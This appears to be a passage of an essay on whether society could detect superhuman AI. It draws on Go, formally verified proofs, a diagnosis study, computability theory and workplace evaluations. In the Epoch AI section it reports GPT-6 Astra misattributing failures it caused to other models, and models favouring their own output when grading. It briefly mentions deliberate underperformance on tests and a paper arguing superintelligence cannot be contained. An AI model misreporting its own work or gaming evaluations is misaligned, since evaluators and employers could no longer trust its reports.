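On 29 December 2016 an unknown account called Magister began to play Go professionals on the Korean server Tygem. It was soon renamed Master, and on 1 January it moved to the Chinese server Fox. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, nearly all at 20 or 30 seconds a move. Its opponents included Ke Jie, Park Jeong-hwan of South Korea and Iyama Yuta of Japan, and it beat them all. Gu Li, a former world champion, offered 100,000 yuan to the first human who could win a game against it.

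Players quickly suspected the account was a program, because no person could keep up that pace, and many guessed it was a new AlphaGo. After the 59th win, the account's operator identified himself as Aja Huang of DeepMind. The company confirmed it on 4 January, six days after the account's first game, when the score stood at 60–0. Ke Jie, who had lost three of the games and had reportedly known what he was facing, wrote that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

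If Master had been exactly as strong as its opponents, its chance of winning 60 straight games would have been 0.5⁶⁰, or about one in 1.15 quintillion. Its chance of winning even the first 20, which took about two days, would have been less than one in a million. Even a player who wins 95% of such games has less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. By the Elo formula, a 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, so Master was probably at least that far ahead of its opponents.

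The anonymous games were a better test than the match with Lee because, for most of the week, the professionals had only the games to judge by and no company's claims. The short time limits did favour a computer, but in May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie 3–0 with three hours on each player's clock. In Go, recognition followed superiority by less than a year, and nobody had come to depend on Go programs for anything that mattered.

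Later events in Go also exposed a weakness in the argument from results. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program rated well above the best humans. He slowly encircled one of KataGo's groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for flaws. Thousands of ordinary games had not revealed the flaw. A long winning record shows that a machine is better against opponents who play as its past opponents did, but a hostile opponent may play differently.

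### The Riemann and Poincaré results

An AI company's commercial interest in a claim matters much less when anyone can check a formal proof of it, as a case from November 2026 illustrates.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had reason to be wary, because claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, and because Anthropic had listed its shares the day before. Alpöge also did not publish an ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released 17 million lines of Lean code, which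 Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

Only three months earlier, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that Claude could not prove the Riemann Hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. On the afternoon of the announcement, Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) still warned that a claimed proof is not an accepted one. Volunteers certified the proof as correct less than a day after Yates's post (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

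They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Alpöge could not have bent it to suit his proof, because it already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.
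- Does the code compile? Dozens of people built it and got the same output file. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), it has 175,187 modules.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

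Checking what a formal statement means catches real errors. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also counted about 38 of 290 results in a large OpenAI release whose Lean code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked him to examine 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a 96-core machine.

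Claude wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese report. The verification would be much less convincing if it relied on that program alone, but Lean's official checker and the third-party ones also accepted the proof.

On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a rival human proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo written in the ordinary way. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Alpöge's proof was longer and stranger, but it won acceptance because people could check it mechanically. By 23 November the news had reached the general public through articles such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026).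 The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer, because its $1 million prize requires formal publication and at least two years of public scrutiny.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof must give people insight, so by their standard the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't one. Their objection is about what the word "proof" means, and someone who accepts it can still believe that the hypothesis is true. A better objection is that the credit isn't Claude's alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. The achievement shows what an expert and a machine can do together, but it doesn't cleanly compare the machine with the best mathematicians.

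In six papers dated 4 December, which OpenAI attributes to an unnamed internal model, the model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In topology, two shapes count as the same if there is a one-to-one match between them that is continuous in both directions. A smooth match must also have a well-defined rate of change everywhere, in both directions. For example, y = x³ matches the number line with itself continuously, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero. The model constructed a space that has a continuous match with the four-dimensional sphere but no smooth one.

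The papers entered a public repository early on 5 December, Universal Time, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). By 7:55 that morning, less than eight hours later, 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) had cited an outside record that the Lean proof had compiled and passed a check of its axioms. The formal proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many of these exotic spheres, and specialists have only begun to examine those.

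The model gave two proofs, and the one that uses a technique Kim Morrison helped to invent has no Lean version. "So maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison (2026) joked the same day in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, before setting up a repository for a formal version and inviting readers to put their own AIs to work on it. Although an expert in the technique, Morrison was readier to rely on the proof that a program had checked than on the one that used it.

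Mathematicians took far longer to check the proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003 in fewer than 70 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) recounts that several groups then worked to fill in the details, and that one of them produced a book of more than 500 pages. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof around 2006. In September 2026, FrenzyMath's mathematicians and AI agents did most of the work of formalising the whole proof in Lean within half a month.

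### A diagnosis study

Medicine is a harder test of the argument. In October 2026 the journal Science published a study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, in which a panel of AI agents questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. The cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine, which prints difficult cases with the diagnosis doctors eventually reached. Because the answers were known, the researchers could grade the AI and the doctors on the same scale. Both had to request information step by step, and the researchers also estimated what the tests would cost.

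The system was right on 83% of these very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Doctors without reference materials were right on only 22% of the 304 hard cases, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. In Microsoft's first results of this kind, published in June 2025, the AI scored up to 85.5% and 21 doctors averaged 20%. Space Daily's *Microsoft's experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) repeats those figures. The newer comparison is fairer, and the system still did much better than the doctors.

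The result does not show that the system is superhuman, because the doctors were generalists who worked alone. In a hospital, specialists or whole teams would usually handle such cases, and the study did not include them, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better. A correct diagnosis may do little for a patient whose disease is untreatable, and real patients may describe their symptoms badly or leave some out.

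The news spread within a day, in reports such as Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). Hospital leaders are recognising the tool's ability more slowly. Sixteen months passed between the first results and the paper in Science, and Microsoft has only now turned to a study with real patients, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

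| Result | Made public | Specialists accept it | Time taken | How they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats chess champion | May 1997 | About 2006 | Nine years | Short matches |
| Perelman's proof (by a human) | November 2002 | About 2006 | Four years | Reading |
| Master's 60 games of Go | 29 December 2016 | By 4 January 2017 | Six days | Wins and losses |
| Microsoft's diagnosis system | June 2025 | Not yet for use in hospitals | At least 16 months | Simulated cases, then patients |
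| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | One day | Formal proof |
| Smooth 4D Poincaré, one counterexample | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | Hours | Formal proof |

These differences depend more on how much of the checking people can leave to a scoreboard or a program than on difficulty. The Riemann proof is longer than anyone could read, and experts accepted it in a day, while they needed years to accept Perelman's 70 pages.

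### Decisions that nobody can score

The argument from results is strong for tasks whose results can be checked, but a society makes most of its largest decisions without a clear measure of success. A government that chooses a pension system or goes to war cannot see what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. The effects arrive late and are hard to separate from those of other events, and citizens disagree about which effects are good.

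A supporter of this view could reply that a machine with a perfect record on checkable tasks deserves trust on tasks that can't be checked. People often trust each other on this basis. But Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap between checkable and open-ended work, which is a reason not to assume that skill at one carries over to the other. Less able judges might be able to assess open-ended work directly, but experiments would have to show whether they can.

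A more promising reply is to turn parts of an open-ended decision into forecasts. A machine that recommends an interest rate can also predict inflation under that rate, and anyone can compare the prediction with what happens. Over enough forecasts, its record would show whether it understands the economy better than the central bank's staff. But if the machine were right in 60% of its disagreements with the bank's committee, which would be a valuable advantage, it would take about 150 disagreements to have an 80% chance of ruling out luck at the usual 5% level. A committee that met eight times a year and disagreed with the machine every time would take 19 years to reach that number, even if economists could always settle afterwards which had been right.

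## The case that superhuman intelligence cannot be detected even in principle

A central bank that compared its forecasts with a machine's for 19 years would eventually learn which was better. On the third view, people could never establish a machine's general superiority, however long they watched it. The best-known argument comes from the theory of computation, which shows that no program can correctly answer certain questions about all other programs. "Is this program superintelligent?" looks like one of those questions. If it is, the date when machines surpass people, S, could pass without anyone being able to confirm it.

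### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a program could try every combination of whole numbers a, b, c (at least 1) and n (at least 3), and stop if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, so for about 350 years nobody could have said whether it would.

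The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose a program called Checker always finishes and always predicts correctly. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping for ever if Checker predicts that the program halts and stopping if Checker predicts that it runs for ever. When Contrary is given its own text, Checker's prediction is wrong either way, so Checker cannot exist.

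Turing's proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still settle individual cases. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, established that the program above never halts.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A program's behaviour is the output, if any, that it gives for each input, and a property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that all such properties are undecidable, which means that no algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer for every program.

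*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with a simple property, adding 1 to any number. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program does this. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, someone could write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then outputs n + 1. Q adds 1 to every number if P halts on x, and outputs nothing if P runs forever. Applying the algorithm to Q would therefore reveal whether P halts on x, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every P.

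The same construction works for other properties, because the second step can be any behaviour that has the property in question. (If programs that never output anything already have the property, the second step should be a behaviour that lacks it.)

### From programs to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI, mainly to the question of whether it can be controlled. They imagined a program that runs P and then harms people. Because it does harm only if P halts, they concluded that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is harmful. In a short section near the end, they added that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". In a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society said the researchers had demonstrated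 this too.

Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program.
2. Displaying superintelligence is a non-trivial property, since some programs would have it and others don't.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property for every program.
4. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether it displays superintelligence.
5. So people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

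The first two steps are hard to dispute for anyone who thinks superintelligent software is possible. The third omits a condition of Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of a program's behaviour. Superintelligence may not be purely a behavioural property.

The last step is the weakest, whether or not the third holds. By Rice's theorem, it is also undecidable whether an arbitrary program adds 1 to its input, yet people know that adding machines have arrived, because nobody needs a method that works for every possible program in order to trust a particular calculator. Alfonseca and colleagues came close to this objection when they observed that people use smartphones with no proof that launching an app will not set off a nuclear war, and are confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They doubted that such confidence would carry over to a superintelligent machine, but that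 doubt is about safety and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

One of their examples has since turned out better than they expected. A busy beaver is the machine that, among all simple machines with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before halting. When the paper appeared, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration, many of its members amateurs, proved that this machine is the five-state busy beaver and checked the proof by computer. Still, no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size.

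### Fox's reply

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) addresses the condition missing from the third step. Matthew Fox, a physicist, distinguishes what a machine computes from how it computes it. Two programs may give the same output for every input even if one is a thousand times slower or ten times longer. Rice's theorem applies to a trait only if any two programs that give the same output for every input either both have the trait or both lack it.

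The theorem doesn't cover the trait of having exactly 100 internal states. Some machines have this trait and others don't, so it is non-trivial, but anyone can decide it by counting. An example closer to intelligence is speed, such as whether a program answers 4 to the question 2 + 2 within a million steps. Anyone can decide this for any program by running it for a million steps and checking the result. The theorem doesn't cover this trait either, because a program that gave the same answers after a long pause would lack it.

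Fox suspects that intelligence is a trait of this kind. He imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year to reply to every query, and thinks people would judge it less intelligent than the real one even if the replies were identical. If intelligence requires answering within some time limit, two programs can give the same replies and still differ in intelligence, so Alfonseca and colleagues cannot derive their conclusion from Rice's theorem alone.

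This exposes a gap in their proof but doesn't show that superintelligence is decidable. Some traits outside the scope of Rice's theorem are still undecidable, such as having 100 states and halting on every input. Fox concludes only that the question remains open until someone supplies a complete formal definition of intelligence.

Even if superhuman intelligence could be detected in principle, that might have little practical value. Suppose a definition limited questions to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, and also limited the time for each answer. An algorithm could then decide whether a machine met the definition by asking it every possible question, but there would be about 10²⁰⁰⁰ questions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

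### Testing one machine

Testing a machine on a random sample of problems makes it unnecessary to test it on every one. Suppose an engineering institute keeps a million design problems with known answers, and long records show that the best human team solves 60% of them when it has a day for each. The institute gives one version of a machine 1,000 of these problems, drawn at random, with a day for each, and it solves 700. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole collection runs from about 67% to 73%. If its true rate were only 60%, its chance of solving 700 or more would be less than one in a billion.

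The institute has strong evidence that this machine is superhuman at these problems, without having read its program or considered any other program. Drawing the sample from a collection of 10²⁰⁰⁰ problems would hardly change the margin of error, which depends almost entirely on sample size. The machine may have seen the answers before or may underperform on purpose, but these are practical problems of test design and are unrelated to undecidability.

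A newer theorem might seem to rule out even this. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no check comparing a new program with an old one can always finish, accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof adapts Turing's by constructing a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. No randomised check can keep its chance of error to a third or less for every program either.

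The institute's test avoids this result because it has a time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a check can be exactly right if it covers a finite list of candidates and counts only what each achieves within a fixed number of steps. A contrary program cannot defeat such a check because it cannot finish running the check on itself in the time allowed. Likewise, a machine with a day for each problem does not have time to simulate a test that lasts 1,000 days.

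But the verdict then covers only what the machine can do within the time limit, which may be misleading. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which a program is updated repeatedly. The first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal this loss. They would also help evaluators avoid overlooking a machine that surpasses people only when it has a month to work on a problem.

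### A measure of intelligence for any agent

The institute's result covers only engineering problems. To detect general superiority, a tester would have to decide which tasks belong in the test and how much each should count. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to do this for any agent at all, whether human, animal or machine. From a survey of definitions by psychologists they distilled one of their own, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

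Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It might be a game of chess, or a game in which the agent earns a dollar whenever it guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
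- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This is called Kolmogorov complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means that the results are added up over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 6 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that got 0.8 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one would score 0.8/8 + 0.2/64 ≈ 0.103. An agent that got 0.2 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score only about 0.041. Deep Blue similarly gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

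Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. Confirming that a description is the shortest would mean running every shorter program and checking that none produces the same environment. Some of those programs would still be running after any given wait, and Turing's theorem shows that no method can always tell whether a program will finish. A search can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions without ever establishing that one is the shortest.

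Legg and Hutter also disagree with Fox about speed. They call resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. By their measure, a ChatGPT that took a year to reply could score as highly as a fast one if its actions were the same. Because the measure depends only on behaviour, Rice's theorem does apply to it, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether its score exceeds a given level. Whether the third step of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument holds therefore depends on which definition of intelligence one accepts.

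Even if K were computable, a more damaging problem would remain, because the length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, under some reference machines, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They chose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment in which doing anything ends all reward for ever. Such a machine is plainly unnatural, but there is no agreed way to identify the natural ones.

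Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A machine that outperformed people only in very complex environments would therefore score hardly any higher than they do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights.

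### What approximations can do

Legg and Veness (2011) used sampling to turn the formula into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated short programs at random and used each as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so the sampling applies the weights without anyone having to calculate K. They dealt with the halting problem by discarding any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. For most agents they drew 10,000 samples. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and with long enough trials the others ranked in the expected order, from a program that tracked which action had the highest average reward to one that modelled its environment and planned ahead. Small changes to the reference machine did not alter the pattern.

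The test is much less useful for comparing programs with people than for comparing programs with each other. Legg and Veness report that in a related test by other researchers, humans did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They suspect that the random patterns in that test suited algorithms better than people. A test that scores Q-learning as highly as a person would lead people to class machines as superhuman decades too early.

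*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses problems that draw on human knowledge. One problem is to continue the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The test excludes sequences with two equally simple continuations. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

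Hernández-Orallo scores a problem's difficulty by adding the information needed to state the rule to a language model, given the part of the sequence already shown, to the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to apply it. A rule that takes forever to apply therefore has an infinite score, and counting time this way removes the obstacle that makes K uncomputable. In practice the test gives an upper bound on the difficulty, because a search may miss a lower-scoring rule.

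A model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, could certify problems that the strongest of twelve tested models could not solve. Certifying was easier because the model started from the rule and only had to check that the sequence followed it. The tested models did worse as the rated difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79), so the ratings are informative. The test therefore lets people set and grade problems beyond their own ability, but only problems that involve finding patterns.

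### Safety is harder to establish than superiority

These theorems are a more serious obstacle to proving a machine safe than to recognising that it is superhuman. A safety guarantee covers every input, so a single catastrophic exception refutes it. A generally superhuman machine only has to be better than people at nearly all tasks, so testing a sample of tasks can support the claim despite a few failures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the theorems to argue that no general procedure can certify that AI systems do what people intend, but it accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

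In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a machine that rewrites itself will keep a safety property after its next modification. He allows that checking one fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle, though it may take impossibly long. To recognise superhuman intelligence, it is often enough to show that a machine had it on a particular date. If the institute's machine changes, the institute can draw another 1,000 problems, and the earlier result still shows that a machine had surpassed the best team by that date.

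The formal results therefore rule out a universal detector that could examine any program and determine without error whether it is superintelligent. People can still gather overwhelming evidence that one machine is superhuman at a stated range of tasks. A defender of the third view can reply that nobody can draw a random sample from "nearly all intellectual tasks" without first deciding which tasks to include and how much each counts. Leike and Hutter's result gives that reply some support, since changing the weights can rank an idle agent near the top. But this difficulty comes from the meaning of "general" and would remain even if every program were easy to analyse.

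## The case that there is no single threshold to recognise

If changing the weights can rank an idle agent near the top, there may be no correct ranking of minds. On the fourth view, the question of whether society will notice when machines surpass people is therefore badly posed. Machines will overtake people at one task this year, at another in ten years and at some tasks never. S, the date when machines surpass people, would then be a long list of dates, with no single moment that society could be late to recognise.

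### Many kinds of thinking

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, made the best-known case for this view in a 2017 essay. He argued that animals are good at different kinds of thinking, so their intelligence does not fit on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, and no one has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly wrote that people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end and a future AI off the chart. He considered this as mistaken as the old ladder of evolution. Cockroaches and humans both descend from an unbroken line of three billion years of successful reproduction, so neither is more evolved.

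Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expected engineers to build hundreds of new kinds of mind that would be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not above it.

He also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do each thing worse than a specialised tool. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, yet no single machine beats an average human at every physical task.

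The trade-off argument compares a general machine with specialised machines, but the comparison that matters is with people. A general AI system that loses to Stockfish at chess could still beat every human player. Trade-offs also apply only when resources are fixed, so a machine with far more computing power than an earlier one can be better at everything the earlier one did.

The analogy with physical work is less reassuring than Kelly made it sound. No tractor could graze, jump a ditch or produce a foal, and there was no year in which machines became better than horses in general. Farmers still replaced horses one job at a time, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

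Rankings also depend on what people mean by intelligence. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) asks podcast guests who rank machines above humans to explain what they are ranking. He contrasts the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, with Bostrom, who roughly equates it with skill at finding means to an end. A program that needed millions of practice games to master a simple card game might do well by Bostrom's standard and badly by Chollet's. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* documents that researchers dispute the concept of generality as well as intelligence.

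Kelly admitted that he might be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence. He thought superhuman AI was very unlikely but not impossible.

### When the date matters less

In his essay, Kelly argues against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists 1,000 times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that biologists who study ageing have to wait for cells to age.

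Kapoor and colleagues took up a similar idea in November 2026, when they announced a non-profit research group called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but mostly only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, while clinical trials still take years. They fault critics of AI for pointing out such delays without asking whether regulators can make drug testing faster.

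Their position allows for machines that surpass people at everything, but makes the date when this happens less important, because slow adoption gives society more time to recognise them. The argument is weaker where adoption requires no reorganisation. An office worker, for example, can start using a chatbot immediately, without a regulator's approval.

Recent scores show the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe between checkable and open-ended work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents did far worse at inventing a machine-learning technique. The target was an improvement recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen.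 The best attempt achieved 15% of the researchers' gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

It is harder to establish that the gap is growing. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, and measures how often human evaluators judge the results to be at least as good as a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The rate is still low, but it has risen sixfold, while scores already near 100% on checkable tests have little room to rise.

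Some tasks also remain hard for machines even though the results are easy to check. One is the card game Slay the Spire, in which each run ends in a clear win or loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

### Six models try an office job

The clearest evidence on open-ended work comes from Epoch AI, which has tested models on its own staff's jobs. The testing began in February 2026, when researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work and found that AI failed every task. Epoch then turned his attempt into a regular evaluation. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design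 of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The researchers graded the work by hand against a checklist of what they would require of a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues stress that a manager would have rejected or sent back work that scored 65%, the highest average in October. Models may have met the easier requirements first, so they aren't necessarily two thirds of the way to doing the job.

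In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own mistake had caused them. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

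In November Hong tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models, however, matched the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a company that let them grade their own work would get inflated scores.

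The 17-point difference supports Kelly. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same two models tie on Epoch's general index of ability, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is only three points behind on a second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Someone who compared only the general scores would miss a large difference in how well the two models do this particular job.

Yet the study also shows that single tasks can have usable thresholds. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Its researchers tested and recognised the ability before they began to rely on it. But they required only acceptable work, and employers who use the same standard may depend on machines for a task well before the machines surpass the best people at it.

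Epoch is one small organisation, and it used only a few tasks. Its researchers were also grading attempts at their own jobs, which makes them expert judges but possibly harsh ones.

### Human-level intelligence, already here or not

In February 2026, Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They answered yes, concluding that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, Nature invited it after they had spent a year discussing the question.

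*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* bases its case on the breadth of what current models can do. Turing wanted evidence of flexible ability across many subjects, and these models perform at a high level in mathematics, science, programming and creative writing. They can also pass as human in conversation, and some readers have preferred certain machine-written literary texts to those of human experts. The paper's conclusion was unusual. In a March 2025 survey it cites, 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

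Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not imply general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) accepts that the best systems can handle more than one kind of problem, but objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to the more loaded term "artificial general intelligence".

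The comment and Epoch's results are compatible because Chen and colleagues ask whether a machine has the breadth of a person, while Epoch asks whether it can replace a particular expert without supervision. Most adults would also fail Epoch's tasks, since few people can design a machine-learning experiment, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. The same model then fell short of Epoch's standard for its staff.

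One way to tell how much of such a disagreement is about words is to ask each side to predict how well a model will do a particular task, such as drafting a hospital's budget. If the predictions match, the two sides disagree only about what to call the ability, and a hospital manager can ignore the argument. If they differ, the manager can give the model the task and see which prediction was right.

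### Recognising intelligence too early

People can also credit a machine with abilities it does not have. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the program ELIZA in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, chose a matching template and swapped the pronouns. If a user typed "I am unhappy about my job", ELIZA could match "I am" and ask, "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

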